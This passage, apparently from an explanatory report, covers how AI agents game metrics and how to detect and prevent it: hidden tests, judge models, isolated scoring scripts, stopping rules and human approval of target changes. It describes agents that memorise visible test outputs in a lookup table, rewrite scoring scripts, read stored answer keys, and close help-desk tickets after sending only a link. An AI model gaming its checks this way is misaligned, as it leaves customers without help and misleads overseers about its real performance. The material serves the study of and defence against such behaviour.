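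If the difference between the measures had been within sampling error, the agent could have continued. Here the company should roll back to the earlier version, because that version did well and the company can identify the change that caused the trouble. Rolling back doesn't help the customers whose problems the agent left unsolved. Staff phoned only 100 people and don't know which of the others still need help, so the company should reopen all 275 tickets of the affected kind closed since the sixth day, except those the calls confirmed as solved. The company should stop the agent if it has altered the log or the measurement, or if nobody can find the cause, because then no version is known to be safe.

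### Three logs that all report success

Full log entries differ depending on whether the agent honestly improved, lowered its target or gamed the metric, but a log that records only whether it met its target would look the same in all three cases.

| Log entry | Honest improvement | Lowered target | Gamed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily target | 70, unchanged | 70, then 50 | 70, then 80 |
| Evidence for the change | None needed | Five days at 50 | Closures are rising |
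| Change of method | Billing fault repaired | None | Sends a link, then closes the ticket |
| Approver | Billing staff, for access | None | None |
| Closed per day | 50, then 72 | 50 | 50, then 80 |
| Audited share solved | 90% | 90% | 90%, then 50% |
| Solved per day | 45, then 65 | 45 | 45, then 40 |

Comparing closures with the original target reveals the problem in the second case, where 50 closures still fall short of 70. Only the change of method and the audited share distinguish the first case from the third. The agent that gamed its metric has the best record of the three if judged by targets and closures alone.

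That agent may not have broken any rule, either. Layered permissions such as Yang's would require approval to lower the target but probably not to raise it. *BenchShield* (2026), a paper on securing agent benchmarks, points out that a run can respect every boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success. An audit that looks only for violations would therefore pass this agent.

### Hidden tests and judge models

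Phoning customers is slow, so a company will want to know how well faster checks detect gaming. Two studies of coding agents seem to have opposite results on this.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features without adding any requirement. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

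gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew with task length, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. However, length only weakly predicts any single result (R² = 0.21).

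In one case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

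Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. The gap is best understood as how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong because the hidden tests are also harder. An honest agent of limited skill would show a gap too, and weaker models did have larger gaps. Showing agents some combined tests did not reliably close the gap, which fell from 35 to 9 points for one database but rose by 25 points for the compiler.

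Hidden tests were much less useful in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and also had judge models read the finished solutions. People reviewed the solutions that any method flagged.

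Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts also passed the hidden tests. The model judges did better on the 145 problems with sound tests. GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and raised one false alarm, and two older models made no errors. However, there were only 12 true cases, and nobody reviewed every unflagged solution.

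The results differ largely because the hidden tests were different. EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random part of the original set, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests had a good chance of passing the hidden ones too. In SpecBench, the hidden tests covered something the visible tests had not checked. The judges' task in EvilGenie was also easy, since they received the problem and a single solution file. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder for larger programs, and cite another study in which it was.

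A judge model is therefore a good choice when it can read the whole piece of work and a shortcut would be visible in it. A hidden measure is more useful when the work is too long to read or success depends on events elsewhere, but it must be a different kind of measure from the visible one. At the help desk, a judge could easily spot replies that contain only a link. Counting closures in a held-back tenth of the tickets would add nothing, while phone calls provide information that the closure count doesn't.

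### Keeping the agent away from its own score

Neither check helps if the agent can rewrite the result. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested protections against cheating by agents that train small models to assess credit risk, recognise images or classify the sentiment of a text. The agent's folder contained the scoring script and the test data, so it could cheat by rewriting the script or training on the test data. The study compared four arrangements, using scripted attacks to see which kinds of cheating were possible and ordinary agents to see what they would do unprompted.

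| Arrangement | Scripted attacks: script rewritten | Scripted attacks: test data used | Ordinary agents: score compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score calculated with an outside copy of the script | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one attack but did not hinder the other. The ordinary agents, which were told only to get a better score, tried to change the scoring in about half of their runs and never tried to read the test data.

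An agent can still edit the script in its folder, but the outside copy makes the edit irrelevant, so the zeros follow from the design. The protection increased median running time by 25 to 31 percent for ordinary agents, which triggered many extra evaluations. Both protections together added about 2 percent for a control agent that changed nothing.

The 50 percent rate is a poor forecast for current agents. The two models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were small and old, and any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, even a confused one. The runs were also split evenly between two agent designs, so the figure might reflect the behavior of only one of them. The case for an outside copy doesn't depend on the exact rate.

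Blocking access to the answers matters in commercial use too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that rewrote their own prompts for work such as contract analysis. Some agents found stored answer keys and scored perfectly, and in one case the pass rate was 100 percent when the true capability was 68 percent. Wahi concludes that a judge model should only advise, and a fixed check it can't override should decide whether to accept each change.

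### Stopping early

If a metric is useful at first and misleading later, a designer could try to stop optimizing it before it misleads. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop that doesn't require observing the true reward.

Like Skalse and colleagues, they treat expected reward as a weighted sum of the frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. Every reward function therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. Training first moves the policy along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, since no action can be taken more than 100% of the time, and training has to turn and follow it. After enough turns, a step that raises the proxy may lower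 the true reward.

Suppose a step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true direction could lie up to θ further away, so the step is certain to be safe only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, which exceeds sin θ exactly when the step is safe. Training should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × highest possible rate of gain.

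With θ at 30 degrees, this means stopping once the proxy rises at less than half its highest possible rate.

In small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most of them would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it where avoiding a decline is essential. The rule also needs an upper limit for θ, and if the designer sets this too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Nobody can calculate the frequencies the rule relies on exactly for a language-model agent, so the work is now mainly of historical and theoretical interest.

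A more recent method uses only test results that a self-revising system already collects. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, compare each proposed version with the current one, task by task. X is 1 if only the new version solves the task, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. As in He's test of failure feedback, a gambler bets, this time that worthwhile improvement has ended. Each task multiplies the stake by

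1 + λ(ε − X),

where ε is the smallest average gain worth having and λ is the size of the bet. With ε at 0.01 and λ at 0.2, a newly failed task multiplies the stake by 1.202, a newly solved one by 0.802 and an unchanged one by 1.002. A new bet starts every round, and the system stops when any of them has multiplied its stake by 20. It then returns the version from just before that bet began, which provides a rule for rolling back as well as stopping.

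In the three main tests, the stopping rule saved between 48 and 92 percent of the tokens, and accuracy on new questions stayed within about one percentage point of the full run. On a set of maths questions, the full run eventually accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, because "A" was often correct. The rule stopped the run eight rounds earlier. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule did not detect the exploit and stopped the run only because progress had ended. If the agent had found the exploit in the second round, the rising score would have counted as a reason to continue.

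### How a held-out measure wears out

A test is no longer held out once somebody uses it to choose between versions of an agent. Each choice favours a version that was lucky on those test items, so the score becomes more inflated with repeated choices. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

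This error can make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. In runs that started from good instructions and used 16 questions, the average reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not improve results over whole runs. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, at about a tenth of the cost of the original search. An error of that size can still hide a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

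Held-out data also stays reliable for longer when each test reveals less about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a procedure called Thresholdout, which checks results from the training data against the held-out data without giving the analyst direct access to it. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false findings that such a reusable set can handle before it stops being reliable grows with the square of its size, so doubling the set allows roughly four times as many.

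The safest arrangement adds a measure that influences neither the agent's work nor the choice between versions. Srikanth and colleagues used outside benchmarks for this, because the private grade they used to select rewrites could not by itself show whether the gains extended beyond the selection tasks. A help desk gets new tickets every day, so if it uses one week's phone calls to choose between two versions of its agent, it can use different customers to estimate how good the winner is.

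### Why small rates matter

Even an agent that passes the audit will probably game its metric occasionally. The lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker was 0.8 percent. At that rate, 500 tasks would produce 500 × 0.008 = 4 expected cases, and if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

A random audit is unlikely to find the affected tasks. If there are four among the 500 and staff check 50, they have about a 34 percent chance of seeing even one. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to check more than half of the tasks. Sampling works well for a fault that affects half the tasks, but a rare fault with serious consequences needs a barrier that prevents it.

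Both assumptions behind the 98 percent figure may be wrong. Gray Swan chose scenarios that give an agent an opportunity to cheat. If only one in twenty ordinary tasks gave that opportunity, the expected number of cases would fall to 0.2 and the chance of at least one to 18 percent. Cases may also cluster, since agents copy accepted cheats from shared records. If cases came in groups of ten, the expected number would still be four, but the chance of at least one would be about 33 percent. The company would see no cases in most batches of 500 and then ten at once, so a month with no cases would be weak evidence of safety.

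### When a person must approve a goal change

The agent can reorder its queue or try a new way of answering without asking, as long as it stays within its existing permissions. A person who had to approve every such change would probably soon approve them all without reading them. The agent should still ask before it loosens a commitment, gains new access, does something hard to undo, or affects how anyone measures success. This last category includes any change to the held-out sample or the log, even one that looks like a repair.

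An increase in a target should also require a person's approval if the metric and the held-out measure are moving in opposite directions, or if nobody has audited the method that made the higher target seem possible.

The approver should not be someone whose performance depends on the metric. The request should include the log of earlier targets, the latest audited figure and the evidence for the change. If the agent has edited its own instructions or code, the request should also include results showing whether the edit fixed the failure shown, whether it fixed related failures, and what the net change was.

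The requirement for an audited method would have caught the help-desk agent on the sixth day, when it raised its target to 80 by relying on an unaudited way of answering. The approver could have phoned ten customers whose tickets the agent had just closed and refused the change if seven or fewer had a solution. If half the problems were unsolved, the approver would refuse the change about 95 percent of the time. If the agent were still solving 90 percent, the approver would wrongly refuse it about 7 percent of the time.
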